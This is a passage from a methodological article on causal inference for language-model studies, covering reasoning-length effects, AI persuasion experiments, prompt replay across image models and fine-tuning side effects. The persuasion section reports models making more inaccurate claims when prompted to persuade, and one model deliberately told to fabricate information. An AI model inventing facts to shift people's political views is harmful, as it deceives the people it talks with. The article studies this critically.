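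The experiment used seven models: Phi-3.5, Mistral 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Each model answered 45 questions five times under each of five instructions, for a total of 7,875 responses. Thirty-one of the questions had no settled answer. Twenty of these were forecasts (such as which two powers will first sign a binding treaty on AI safety), nine involved invented terms or institutions, and two were strategic dilemmas. All 31 offered "cannot be determined" as an option, and only that option counted as correct. The other 14 questions were controls with definite answers, six in multiplication and eight in probability.

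The table shows how often the models chose "cannot be determined" on the unsettled questions. The step counts come from an earlier pilot with 150 responses from Mistral 7B alone, because the main results don't include the number of steps for each instruction.

| Instruction | Steps in the pilot | "Cannot be determined" in the main study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 1 | 77.1% |
| Three steps or fewer | 5 | 66.5% |
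| About seven steps | 10 | 64.7% |
| About fifteen steps, "considering multiple angles" | 15 | 64.4% |
| Step by step, no limit | 7 | 62.1% |

The registered test compared the direct prompt with the other four combined. Accuracy fell by 12.7 points on the unsettled questions but by only 1.7 on the controls. A Bayesian logistic regression that allowed for differences between models and questions estimated the drop on the unsettled questions at 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5). The raw figure is easier to interpret because every model answered every question under every instruction, which makes 12.7 points a fair estimate of the average effect for these models and questions. The regression estimate is probably larger partly because it converts an effect on a typical question into a change at the average accuracy, whereas accuracy can barely change on questions that the models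 almost always get right or wrong.

Bogdan compares how accuracy varies with the realised number of reasoning steps on the unsettled questions and on the controls. In an ordinary regression, the difference between the two slopes was +0.416 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.271 to 0.560). Relative to the controls, an increase of one standard deviation in steps multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, so reasoning appeared to help where the theory predicted harm. The difference was −0.53 (−0.86 to −0.20) when the assigned instruction was used as an instrument for the number of steps, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6.

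Bogdan attributes the positive result to confounding, since a model may write many steps because it is working carefully or because it is lost. This is plausible, but the comparison with the controls could also make the result positive if long answers to the multiplication questions were usually wrong and length made no difference on the unsettled questions. The ordinary regression was also sensitive to how steps were counted. The difference became −0.39 when Bogdan counted paragraphs instead of sentences.

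The negative instrumented result agrees with the registered test but isn't independent evidence, because both rely on the same random assignment. It adds the claim that the number of steps causes the drop in accuracy, which the table gives reasons to doubt. Most of the drop comes between the direct prompt and the request for at most three steps. If the pilot's step counts held for all seven models, those first four extra steps would each lower accuracy by about 2.7 points, and the next ten by about 0.2 points each. The prompt with no limit had the lowest accuracy, although in the pilot it produced fewer steps than the seven-step prompt. Other models may well write more steps without a limit, but the figures fit a simpler account in which any request to reason makes the models less likely to abstain, and the number of steps hardly matters.

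The scoring is consistent with this account. "Accuracy" on the unsettled questions is the rate of abstention, so a best guess about a future treaty counts as an error even though the model may have reasoned well. The controls can't rule out a general decline in abstention, because abstaining was never the correct answer to the control questions. A better control would include answerable questions on which models often abstain. If requests to reason reduced abstention on those questions too, accuracy on them would rise.

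Some of the unsettled questions may also have answers. One pilot question defines a "fnobel of order n" as a sequence in which $a_{k+1} \le a_k(1 + 1/k)$, and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, … is a fnobel of order 1. The sequence satisfies the inequality at every step, so "yes" is at least defensible, although the definition never says what the order means. (On this question, Mistral chose "cannot be determined" more often when it reasoned at greater length, the reverse of the predicted pattern.)

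The effect also varied widely between models. It was large in all three Qwen models. In GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was in the same direction, but the intervals included zero, and in Phi-3.5 reasoning helped. None of the seven models was trained to reason at length. When Bogdan allowed the effect to differ between questions, which is necessary for a claim about new questions, the probability that the interaction was negative fell to 0.935, just below the registered threshold of 0.95.

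Bogdan amended the registered plan before the main data collection. The original plan used realised steps as the main variable, and the prediction would have failed outright under that plan. Amending it was correct because the number of steps is not randomly assigned, but the verdict depended on this change. Bogdan later departed from the plan to use expert ratings, leaving out the 46 questions that needed them and scoring the rest automatically.

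The limit of 2,048 tokens per response might have cut off some long answers before they reached a conclusion. The scoring program could read an answer in all 7,875 responses, but it used the last sentence when the final-answer line was missing, so a truncated response to an unsettled question would usually count as wrong. Fifteen steps normally fit within the limit, so truncation is unlikely to explain a drop that is already 10.6 points at three steps. The study is a single-author preprint, but Bogdan has released the responses and code, so others can count the missing final-answer lines and the steps under each instruction.

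### When the cause is what a reader notices

The Wald ratio can also separate what a text contains from what its readers perceive. In an appendix, Imai and Nakamura return to the candidate biographies and ask how much believing that a candidate has a military background changes a reader's rating. Comparing readers who noticed such a background with readers who didn't would be misleading because veterans, for instance, may be more likely both to notice a mention of the army and to like the candidate.

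The solution is to use the coded feature, whether the biography actually mentions military service, as an instrument for the perceived one. The coded feature may still be related to other features of the text, so the method adjusts for these with the same kind of summary $f$ as before. The neural network now predicts two things from the summary: the rating, and whether the reader perceives a military background. If $\mu_1(f)$ and $\mu_0(f)$ are the predicted ratings with and without the coded feature, and $m_1(f)$ and $m_0(f)$ are the predicted probabilities of perceiving it, the effect is

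$$\beta = \frac{E[\mu_1(f) - \mu_0(f)]}{E[m_1(f) - m_0(f)]}$$

The final estimate also corrects for prediction errors, as in double machine learning. Suppose mentioning a military background raised the share of readers who perceive one from 5% to 75%, an increase of 0.70. Dividing the earlier estimate of 4.9 points for the mention itself by 0.70 would give an effect of 7 points for perceiving the background. This estimate applies only to readers who perceive a military background when the biography mentions one and not otherwise. Monotonicity seems a safe assumption here, since few readers would perceive a military background only when the biography omits it.

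The exclusion restriction is less likely to hold. Imai and Nakamura acknowledge that a mention of the army could influence readers who don't notice it. Some of the 4.9 points would then come from those readers, and attributing all of it to the readers who noticed would make 7 points an overestimate. Measuring perception is also awkward, because asking about military service before the rating draws attention to it. Imai and Nakamura suggest asking afterwards, although the rating may then affect the answer.

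In the loan study, the religious sentence could similarly serve as an instrument for whether the model assumes the applicant is religious. The researcher could ask the model what it assumed after it has written its decision, so that the question cannot affect the decision. But if the sentence also leads the model to assume that the applicant is older, and the assumed age affects the decision, the exclusion restriction fails.

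## Checking whether an instruction works only through the intended path

An instruction to reason at length can affect the answer in ways other than through length. The instruction is still in the prompt when the model writes its answer, so the answer can depend on it directly. The instruction also changes what the reasoning contains and how it sounds. In Bogdan's study, for example, the request for about fifteen steps also asked the model to consider several angles. Researchers should therefore assume that the exclusion restriction is at least slightly false and work out how much that matters.

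### How a direct effect distorts the estimate

Let $p$ be the first stage, the number of steps that the instruction adds, and let $g$ be the instruction's effect on accuracy by every path except length. If each step changes accuracy by $\beta$, the instruction changes accuracy by $\beta p + g$ in total. The Wald ratio divides this total by $p$:

$$\frac{\beta p + g}{p} = \beta + \frac{g}{p}$$

The estimate is therefore off by $g/p$. In the earlier invented example, the instruction added 6 steps and the ratio was −0.01 per step. Suppose $g = -0.03$, so the instruction would lower accuracy by 3 points even if it added no steps. The shift is then −0.005, and half of the estimated harm per step comes from the instruction's direct effect. If the instruction had added only half a step, the shift would be −0.06, and a true effect of −0.005 per step would be estimated as −0.065.

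More runs don't remove this bias, and neither does the Anderson–Rubin test, which is valid only if $g$ is zero. A more forceful instruction reduces the bias only if it increases the number of added steps, $p$, by a larger factor than it increases the direct effect, $g$. If it doubles $p$ and triples $g$, the bias grows by 50%.

### Prompts that make a model state more facts

The same problem arises in research on political persuasion, with factual claims in place of reasoning steps. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. Each participant in the treatment groups talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after.

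The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Most of the others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, drawing out the person's views before arguing (known as deep canvassing), or presenting many facts and pieces of evidence. This last prompt, the information prompt, worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

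GPT-4o then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. On a sample of messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more, by 0.30 points per additional claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated these figures from the average for each prompt instead of from individual conversations, because random assignment of the prompts gave them "exogenous variation" (variation that doesn't depend on the participants). Using averages removes one source of confounding. An interested participant may ask more questions, and so draw out more claims, and may also be easier to persuade. Random assignment gives each prompt about the same share of such people.

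When the only instruments are the groups themselves, two-stage least squares essentially fits a line through the group averages. The 0.30 points would therefore be the effect of one claim if the prompts changed opinions only by changing the number of claims. The researchers don't call the prompts instruments or state this assumption, and they mostly describe the result as an association. But in their abstract, they conclude that prompting and extra training increased persuasion by exploiting the models' ability to deploy information.

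In a second analysis, the researchers predicted the number of claims from everything they had randomised, including the model, its extra training, the prompt and whether the model had information about the participant. The predicted number explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across these conditions. This calculation also has two stages, but 44% isn't the share of the effect that passes through claims. If every condition that added claims also made the model sound proportionally more confident, and only the confidence persuaded anyone, claims would explain 100% of the variation without having any effect. The exclusion restriction is also harder to defend here than for the prompts alone, since changing the model changes far more than the number of claims.

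### What else the information prompt changed

The information prompt also lowered the share of accurate claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, from 78% under the other prompts to 62%. If false claims persuade better than true ones, perhaps because a model can invent a statistic that fits its argument exactly, some of the gain in persuasion came from the false claims.

To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told another model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and they take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is only a by-product. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the test is too weak to show what a 16-point drop in accuracy would do. In all three experiments, inaccurate claims had no significant positive association with persuasion after the researchers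 adjusted for the total number of claims, which is somewhat better evidence.

The same information prompt had very different effects on newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested it with seven models and 19,145 participants, on the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. On average, it persuaded no better than a plain request to persuade. With GPT-5, the plain prompt shifted support by 20.4 percentage points and the information prompt by 11.0, although the information prompt led models to cite more sources and numbers. If evidence persuades people, and the prompt works only by adding evidence, this drop shouldn't happen. Either the extra evidence made GPT-5 less convincing, or the prompt changed something else that affected persuasion.

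There are some candidates for what else changed. Another model rated the conversations and found fewer appeals to moral values under the information prompt. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 also stood out for urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, and such appeals had the strongest association with changes in opinion. (The researchers did not randomise these appeals, so the association may not be causal.)

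Forbidding facts has the same weakness as requesting them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) told models not to use facts and found that this made the models less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le object that such a ban may make a model worse at the whole task, so the loss of persuasion can't be attributed to the missing facts alone.

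### Limiting how much the model can write

A follow-up study changed the number of claims without mentioning facts to the model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace, which cut its messages to 55 words with a delay of 92 seconds. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5).

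Treating the limit as an instrument for claims gives 4.2/25, or about 0.17 points per claim. But the limit also shortened the messages and slowed them down, and either change could affect the outcome regardless of the number of claims. For example, a reader who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to think of counterarguments. The limit barely changed the number of turns per conversation (6.4 against 6.5), which rules out that alternative path.

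The participants' ratings of their conversation partner also changed. On scales from 0 to 100, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the limit mainly affected information. But ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and of enjoyment by 6.4, more than half as much, and ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5. Some of these changes may result from persuasion, since people who find an argument convincing may also enjoy the conversation more. Even so, these changes make it hard to argue that the limit acted through claims alone.

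The debaters' results raise another doubt. After coaching, they made about 5 claims per conversation and persuaded people exactly as well as the limited AI, which made 12. At 0.17 points per claim, the AI's extra claims should have added about 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. But the study plots persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims. On that scale, the drop in persuasion between 37 claims and 12 implies that going from 5 to 12 should add more than 3 points, which is outside the margin of error. The debaters may have made up the difference by choosing better claims or by answering people's objections more directly.

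A better design would limit length in one group of conversations, speed in a second, both in a third and neither in a fourth. This would separate the effect of waiting from the effect of reading less. To separate the effect of claims from the effect of words, the researchers would also need to vary the number of claims in messages of the same length. In their data, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words when both were in the same model, but nobody had randomised the two separately.

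### Comparing several instructions

A researcher with several instruments for the same cause can check whether they agree. This is called an overidentification test, because one instrument would be enough to calculate the effect and the others are spare. Instruction $j$ gives the ratio

$$\beta + \frac{g_j}{p_j}$$

If no instruction has a direct effect and every step has the same effect, all the ratios estimate $\beta$ and should differ only by chance. The Sargan test and Hansen's J test are the standard ways to check whether the ratios differ by more than chance would explain.

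Agreement between the ratios doesn't show that the direct effects are zero. Suppose three instructions add 6, 4 and 2 steps and lower accuracy by 6, 4 and 2 points, so that each has a ratio of −0.01 per step. The ratios would be the same if the steps did no harm and each instruction instead lowered accuracy by making the model's answers more hesitant, in proportion to the number of steps it added. This is because the test can only detect differences in $g_j/p_j$. Several wordings of "reason at length" are therefore poor instruments to compare, since they probably share the same direct effect. Comparing instruments that work differently, such as a word limit and a forced first token like "Okay", is more informative. Noisy ratios may also agree only because they are too imprecise for the test to detect a difference.

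Disagreement between estimates from different instructions is ambiguous too, because the instructions may lengthen the reasoning on different questions, and the effect of a step may depend on how many there already are. In the persuasion studies, the estimate was 0.30 points per claim with random prompts and 0.17 with the limit on the AI's writing. One or both of these interventions may have direct effects, but the studies also used different models, and one more claim probably adds less to a conversation with 30 claims than to one with 5.

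The eight persuasion prompts could have provided a test of this kind within a single study. If claims were the only path and each claim had the same effect, the averages for the eight prompts would lie on a straight line, apart from sampling error, and the correlation adjusted for that error would be 1. The reported correlation, which is adjusted this way, is 0.76, but its interval of 0.05 to 0.99 is too wide to distinguish an almost perfect line from almost no relationship.

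### Looking for an effect where length cannot change

Researchers can measure the instruction's direct effect by preventing it from changing the length of the reasoning. For example, they can leave the instruction in the prompt but make the model answer at once in a single word. If accuracy still differs with and without the instruction, length can't be the reason. Suppose the instruction lowers accuracy by 2 points in this condition and by 6 points in ordinary runs, where it adds 6 steps. Subtracting the direct effect leaves a 4-point drop, or about 0.7 points per added step instead of 1.

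The subtraction assumes that the direct effect is the same in both conditions, which may be wrong. A prompt that asks for long reasoning and then prevents it is contradictory, and that contradiction, which is absent from ordinary runs, may itself affect the output. The check also misses any effect the instruction has through the content of the reasoning, because it removes the reasoning.

Alternatively, the model can reason normally, but only on questions where pilot runs show that the instruction adds no steps. Changes in content can then show up as well. These questions shouldn't be so easy that the model always gets them right, since the instruction's effect can't be seen in answers that never vary. Even on suitable questions, the direct effect may differ from the one on the questions the study is about.

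### Reporting how large a direct effect would have to be

These checks rarely show that the direct effect is exactly zero, but they can suggest a plausible range for it. If the instruction's total effect on accuracy is $r$, and the direct effect lies between $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$, then

$$\frac{r - g_{\max}}{p} \;\le\; \beta \;\le\; \frac{r - g_{\min}}{p}$$

With $r = -0.06$, $p = 6$ and a direct effect of at most 3 points in either direction, the effect of a step is between −0.015 and −0.005, so the conclusion that steps do harm still holds. It would fail only if the direct effect accounted for the whole 6-point drop. A report should give this tipping point so that readers can judge whether a direct effect that large is plausible.

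The range also has to allow for sampling error. In the persuasion follow-up, the limit reduced the AI's persuasive effect by between 2.8 and 5.5 points. If the slow replies and the less enjoyable conversation could explain up to 2 of those points, the effect of a claim is between 0.03 points (0.8/25) and 0.22 points (5.5/25). If the delay could explain 3 points, we can't rule out that claims had no effect.

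### Answering in a fresh call without the instruction

With a language model, the researcher can also remove the instruction before the model answers:

1. Run the model with the request for long or short reasoning, and save the reasoning but not the final answer.
2. Start a new run with an empty context. Give the model the question, the saved reasoning and a neutral request for an answer, with the same wording in both arms.
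3. Compare the accuracy of these new answers between the arms.

The second run omits the instruction, which closes the direct path from the instruction to the answer. But the path stays partly open if the reasoning repeats the instruction ("I should give at least ten steps"), so the researcher should search for such sentences. It also stays partly open if the reasoning already states an answer, because the instruction may have affected that answer directly and the second run may copy it. The researcher should report how often this happened in each arm.

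Some commercial services show only a summary of the reasoning, which rules out this design. Where the design is possible, the model may treat the text inserted in the second run differently from reasoning it has just written. Using the same procedure in both arms makes the comparison fair, but the effect may still differ from the effect in ordinary use.

The design also leaves open every path through the content of the reasoning. If the request for long reasoning makes the model list more of an applicant's weaknesses, those weaknesses are in the saved text and can affect the new decision. Suppose that the instruction changes some other feature of the text by an amount $s$, and that each unit of this feature changes accuracy by $\delta$. Even with a perfect fresh call, the Wald ratio is then

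$$\beta + \frac{\delta s}{p}$$

This is the earlier bias formula with $g = \delta s$. A fresh call can therefore make the instruction a credible instrument for the reasoning text as a whole, but not for its length.

### Whether length is a single cause

The content of the extra text seems to matter more than its amount. When Wang and Reid compared answers that followed the same plan, Qwen3-4B's correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy gave way to an association of about zero. (The second result is a difference in accuracy, not a correlation, so the two numbers don't measure how much the association shrank.)

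Another model labelled the text that the longer answers added, without knowing which answers were correct. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when only the longer answer was correct than when only the shorter one was. Checking was more common when only the longer answer was correct, both in the R1-Distill models, where length helped slightly, and in independently trained reasoning models. Nobody randomised the checks, so this doesn't prove that they caused the correct answers.

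Wang and Reid's experiment with inserted text supports the same conclusion. They gave six models a concise solution, the same solution padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning, or a fuller solution about as long as the padded one. Padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points compared with the concise version. All six models were more accurate with the fuller solution than with the padded one, by 2 to 25 points.

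These results are a problem for any study that treats "one more step" as a single cause. Suppose that asking the model to check its work adds 6 steps, 2 of them checks, and raises accuracy by 3 points. Suppose also that asking for more detailed explanations adds 6 steps, none of them checks, and leaves accuracy unchanged. The Wald ratio is half a point per step for the first instruction and zero for the second, so the estimate from a study that used only one instruction would depend on which one it chose.

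With both instructions, a researcher can separate the two causes. If $\beta$ is the effect of a step and $\kappa$ is the additional effect when that step is a check, then

$$6\beta + 2\kappa = 0.03, \qquad 6\beta = 0$$

A step by itself has no effect, and a check raises accuracy by 1.5 points. This calculation needs at least as many instruments as causes, and the instruments must change the causes in different proportions. It also assumes that neither instruction affects accuracy in any other way, such as by changing the model's plan. If that isn't believable, the researcher can still report how much each instruction changed accuracy and how many steps and checks it added, because estimating those effects requires only random assignment.

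## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a mediator

Mediation analysis aims to measure the direct effect that an instrumental analysis has to assume is zero. In the earlier example, a bank's loan officers write fuller prompts after the bank replaces its model with a newer one. If decisions improve, the bank may want to know how much they would have improved with the old prompts.

### Four effects and what they compare

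Let $x = 1$ stand for the new model and $x = 0$ for the old one. $M(x)$ is the prompt an officer writes when working with model $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is 1 if model $x$ makes the right decision on prompt $m$. The model and the prompt don't have to match, so $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the outcome when model $x$ receives a prompt written for model $x'$.

| Effect | Definition | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
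| Total | $E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))]$ | The new and old models, each with the prompts officers write for it |
| Natural direct | $E[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))]$ | The two models, both with prompts written for the old one |
| Natural indirect | $E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))]$ | The two sets of prompts, both on the new model |
| Controlled direct | $E[Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)]$ | The two models, both with a prompt $m$ that the researcher picks |

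In a natural effect, the mediator takes the value it would have under one of the two treatments. The natural direct and indirect effects in the table add up to the total effect because $Y(1, M(0))$ is added in one and subtracted in the other, so it cancels. The controlled direct effect depends on the mediator value the researcher picks, such as the standard reasoning text in the loan study.

### Why people make this difficult

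Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, show how the problem in Pearl's aspirin example arises in a study of 1,801 unemployed workers. The study randomly assigned workers to job-search workshops or a booklet of tips. Its designers expected the workshops to reduce depression by making people more confident about finding work. To measure the direct effect, a researcher needs to know how depressed a worker would be after attending the workshop but with the confidence they would have had without it, a combination that never occurs.

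The usual way out is to assume that, within each group, workers with different levels of confidence are otherwise comparable. Leaving aside the background characteristics that a real analysis would adjust for, the missing average is then

$$E[Y(1, M(0))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid M = m, X = 1]\; P(M = m \mid X = 0)$$

This takes the average depression at each level of confidence among people who attended the workshops and weights it by how common that level was among people who didn't. Randomising attendance doesn't justify the assumption because, for example, people with supportive families may be both more confident and less depressed.

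The workshops lowered depression by about 0.047 points on a five-point scale. Of that, 0.016 points passed through confidence, and only this indirect effect was statistically significant. It is also sensitive to hidden confounding. Imai, Keele and Tingley calculate that one of its confidence intervals would include zero if the unexplained parts of confidence and depression had a correlation of only about 0.06 in absolute value.

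### Replaying saved prompts on another model

The bank can measure $Y(1, M(0))$ directly by saving the prompts that officers wrote for the old model and sending them to the new one. Jahani and colleagues used this method, called replay, in their experiment with image generators, and point out that it needs fewer assumptions than ordinary mediation analysis. No officer has to work with both models if the bank assigns the models at random, because the officers with the old model then write, on average, the prompts that the others would have written for it.

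Replay requires a prompt to make sense on a model it was not written for. Prompts from an ordinary chat often don't, because a request like "make it shorter" refers to an answer that only the original model gave. To avoid this problem, Jahani and colleagues had the image generator start afresh at every attempt. They told participants this, but many second prompts still referred to the first, and image quality dipped on the second attempt in both groups.

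In the December 2023 experiment, 1,893 participants each tried to copy one of 15 target images and could earn a bonus for a close match. For the replay, the researchers generated ten images per prompt on each model and averaged their similarity to the target, since one prompt can produce quite different images. They also reran every prompt on its original model during the same period, so that they would not mistake an update to the hosted service for a difference between models.

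In the replay, an estimated 51% of DALL-E 3's gain over DALL-E 2 came from the model and about 49% from the users' changed prompts. These estimates are imprecise. The reported p-value for the prompts' effect, 0.024, implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, from a small fraction of the total gain of 0.0164 to most of it. The prompts' share was 45% with another measure of image similarity, and 56% after the researchers standardised the scores within each image and attempt.

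Comparing the groups' first attempts provides a partial check without replay. Nobody had seen any output by then, so a difference between the groups can't come from adapted prompts. The researchers' fitted line puts the gap between the models at about 0.013 on the first attempt and 0.022 on the tenth. The gap would be expected to grow if people learn to write for the better model. But the starting gap is larger than the 0.0084 that the replay attributes to the model, so the model may account for somewhat more than half of the effect. The two figures are still compatible, since the line's starting point has a standard error of 0.0037.

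Automatic rewriting in the third group removed 58% of DALL-E 3's gain (95% interval 40% to 76%), but the data don't establish that it cancelled the half that came from people's prompts. The researchers did not replay this group's prompts, so they can't separate the damage that the rewriting did to each prompt from any change in how people wrote. The service also rewrote prompts in the comparison group, because OpenAI offered no way to switch the feature off. The researchers added a hidden request to leave the prompt alone, but the service still altered 59% of prompts, though less heavily. The model's estimated direct effect therefore includes the effect of some unwanted rewriting.

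### Why the order of replay matters

The 51–49 split changes the model first and the prompts second. A researcher can also go the other way, by sending the new prompts to the old model and then changing the model:

$$\text{Total} = E[Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))] + E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(1))]$$

Here are the four combinations in the image study, relative to DALL-E 2 with the prompts written for it:

| Images drawn by | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
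| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

If the prompts change first, their share is only about an eighth, and the model gets the rest. The two orders agree only when the model and the prompts don't interact, and here they do. Changing only the model gains 0.0084 and changing only the prompts gains 0.0020, which leaves 0.0060 that appears only when both change. How to divide that remainder is a matter of convention, and each order assigns all of it to whichever change comes second.

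This can also keep the direct and indirect effects from adding up to the total effect. If a report gives the direct effect with the old prompts (0.0084) and the indirect effect on the old model (0.0020), their sum is 0.0060 less than the total. Readers may take the difference for an error unless the report says what stayed fixed in each comparison.

Averaging the two orders, as one of Imai, Keele and Tingley's formulas does, would attribute about 30% of the effect to the prompts. This is a reasonable summary if a single number is needed, but it doesn't answer a practical question. For a company that wants to upgrade and keep its library of old prompts, the relevant figure is 0.0084. For one considering teaching staff to write fuller prompts before the upgrade, it is 0.0020 ($p = 0.56$). The sign of that second figure is uncertain, since the corresponding difference in standardised scores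 is −0.033. If the new prompts did slightly worse on the old model, this order would attribute a negative share of the effect to the prompts and more than 100% to the model.

### Evidence from text models

DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are now old models, and copying an image is an unusual task. The published version adds a second task and has 3,750 participants. Jahani and colleagues conclude there that the importance of adaptation depends critically on the structure of the task. The figure of roughly half applies to the task with a fixed goal.

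A comparable split for people using recent text models is hard to find. The closest evidence concerns prompts that software tuned for one model and researchers then tried on another:

- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), transferred prompts raised accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairs of models, lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in two.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), they lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on a test of whether one statement follows from another.
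- *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports a prompt, tuned for a smaller model, that also raised a larger model's success on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%. The smaller model reached 91% with the same prompt.

None of these studies measures how much of an upgrade's benefit comes from users, but they make it likely that prompts and models interact in text as well as in images. In the bracket-matching task, someone who kept the tuned prompt and moved to the larger model would lose 11 points, so a direct effect can be negative even when the new model is generally more capable.

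Timing is another difficulty. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that a company testing a new model on its existing users may miss improvements that those users have not yet learned to ask for. Suppose the old model was bad at spreadsheets, so people stopped asking about them. If the new model is good at spreadsheets but otherwise no better, a trial in the first week will find no gain, because almost nobody sends a spreadsheet. In the notation above, the users still write $M(0)$ and the trial measures only the direct effect.

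A longer trial can also mislead if users start making harder requests. Suppose the model succeeds on 90% of ordinary requests and 80% of spreadsheet requests, and spreadsheets grow from none to a tenth of all requests. The overall success rate then falls from 90% to 89%, even though people are getting help they could not get before. The image study avoided this problem because everyone had a fixed target to copy. A product trial should measure what users get done rather than the success rate per prompt.

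### Using a prompt to set the mediator

Replay works when the mediator is a separate text, such as a user's prompt or (with complications) a chain of thought, but not when it is a feature of the same output in which the researcher measures the outcome. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, faced this problem with response length.

Han trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to answer in brief Korean prose instead of long bulleted lists. The median response length fell from more than 1,300 characters to 152. The training had nothing to do with investment advice, but the model also began to leave out investment warnings, such as that a customer may lose the principal. Han used two pattern-matching programs to check for the warnings that Korean industry rules call for. The strict program found them in 27.6% of cases before the training and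 6.1% after it, and the looser one in 36.4% and 14.0%, a drop of about 22 points on both measures.

Shorter answers have less room for warnings, so length is an obvious candidate mediator. Han first tried adding length to a regression of disclosure on training. This reversed the sign of the training's effect, which would mean that the trained model gave more warnings than the original at any given length. Han rejects the result because training changes length, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can introduce bias. One likely problem is that warnings themselves make a response longer.

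Han then assigned the length by asking both models for responses of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters on a larger set of 192 questions. Han left every response enough room to finish, because cutting responses off would have removed any warnings at the end. The table shows the trained model's disclosure rate minus the original's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Length requested | Looser program | Strict program |
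| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 characters | −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.2) | −1.0 (−2.7 to 0.7) |
| 200 characters | +0.7 (−1.6 to 2.9) | −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.6) |
| 400 characters | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) |
| 800 characters | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) |

The 22-point gap shrinks to between 3 and 5 points at the two longer lengths and is undetectable at the two shorter ones. Each row is roughly a controlled direct effect, with the mediator fixed at the requested length. The method can also detect effects that don't depend on length. Another version of the model that Han trained further to include the warnings gave 60 to 82 points more of them than the original at every requested length, even though it wrote less.

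The small gaps at 100 and 200 characters are weak evidence on their own, because the original model may also leave out most warnings at those lengths, and two models that rarely give warnings can't differ by much. Even the 800-character target is well below the original model's usual length of about 1,480, so the experiment doesn't cover the lengths at which that model normally writes. The models also miss their targets. When asked for 800 characters, the original wrote a median of 1,062, while the version trained on warnings wrote 620. If the model trained for brevity also fell short, length could still explain some of the remaining 3 to 5 points.

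The measurements may also be unreliable. Han did not check either program against human judgement, and the two programs agree much more often on some versions of the model than on others. Han didn't record which model the server had loaded for the disclosure runs, so some of those runs could have used the wrong model.

### Reproducing an effect without explaining it

Han concludes that a change in requested length alone is sufficient to produce most of the gap, but that the experiment doesn't identify length as the mediator. Identifying it would require showing that the training reduced the warnings by making the responses shorter, and the same numbers could arise in another way.

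Suppose the original model puts its warnings in the last item of a bulleted list. The training removed almost all lists (the share of responses with bullets fell from 97.3% to 0.6%), which would both remove the warnings and shorten the response. A request for 150 characters would also remove the lists, and a request for 800 might bring them back in both models. Changing the requested length would then reproduce the gap even though the loss of lists was the real cause. In that case, someone trying to repair the model couldn't restore the warnings by asking for longer prose.

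A better test would match the lengths question by question. The researcher would record the length of the original model's response to each question, ask the trained model for a response of that length, and then repeat the process with the models swapped. This would approximate $Y(1, M(0))$ and $Y(0, M(1))$ with length as the mediator, provided the request changes nothing else that affects the warnings. Pasting the original response into the trained model would not help, because this would carry over the original model's warnings too. Keele, Tingley and colleagues warn in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention* that even randomising both the treatment and the intermediate variable is not enough to identify a mechanism. The earlier example of links that vary from one application to the next shows one way identification can fail.

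Some calculations look like mediation analysis but are only arithmetic. Han also asked the models Korean questions that don't contain enough information for an answer, so the right reply is "unknown". If $A$ is the share of questions that a model answers anyway and $L$ is the share of those answers that follow a stereotype, then users see stereotyped answers at the rate $S = AL$, and the change between two models is

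$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

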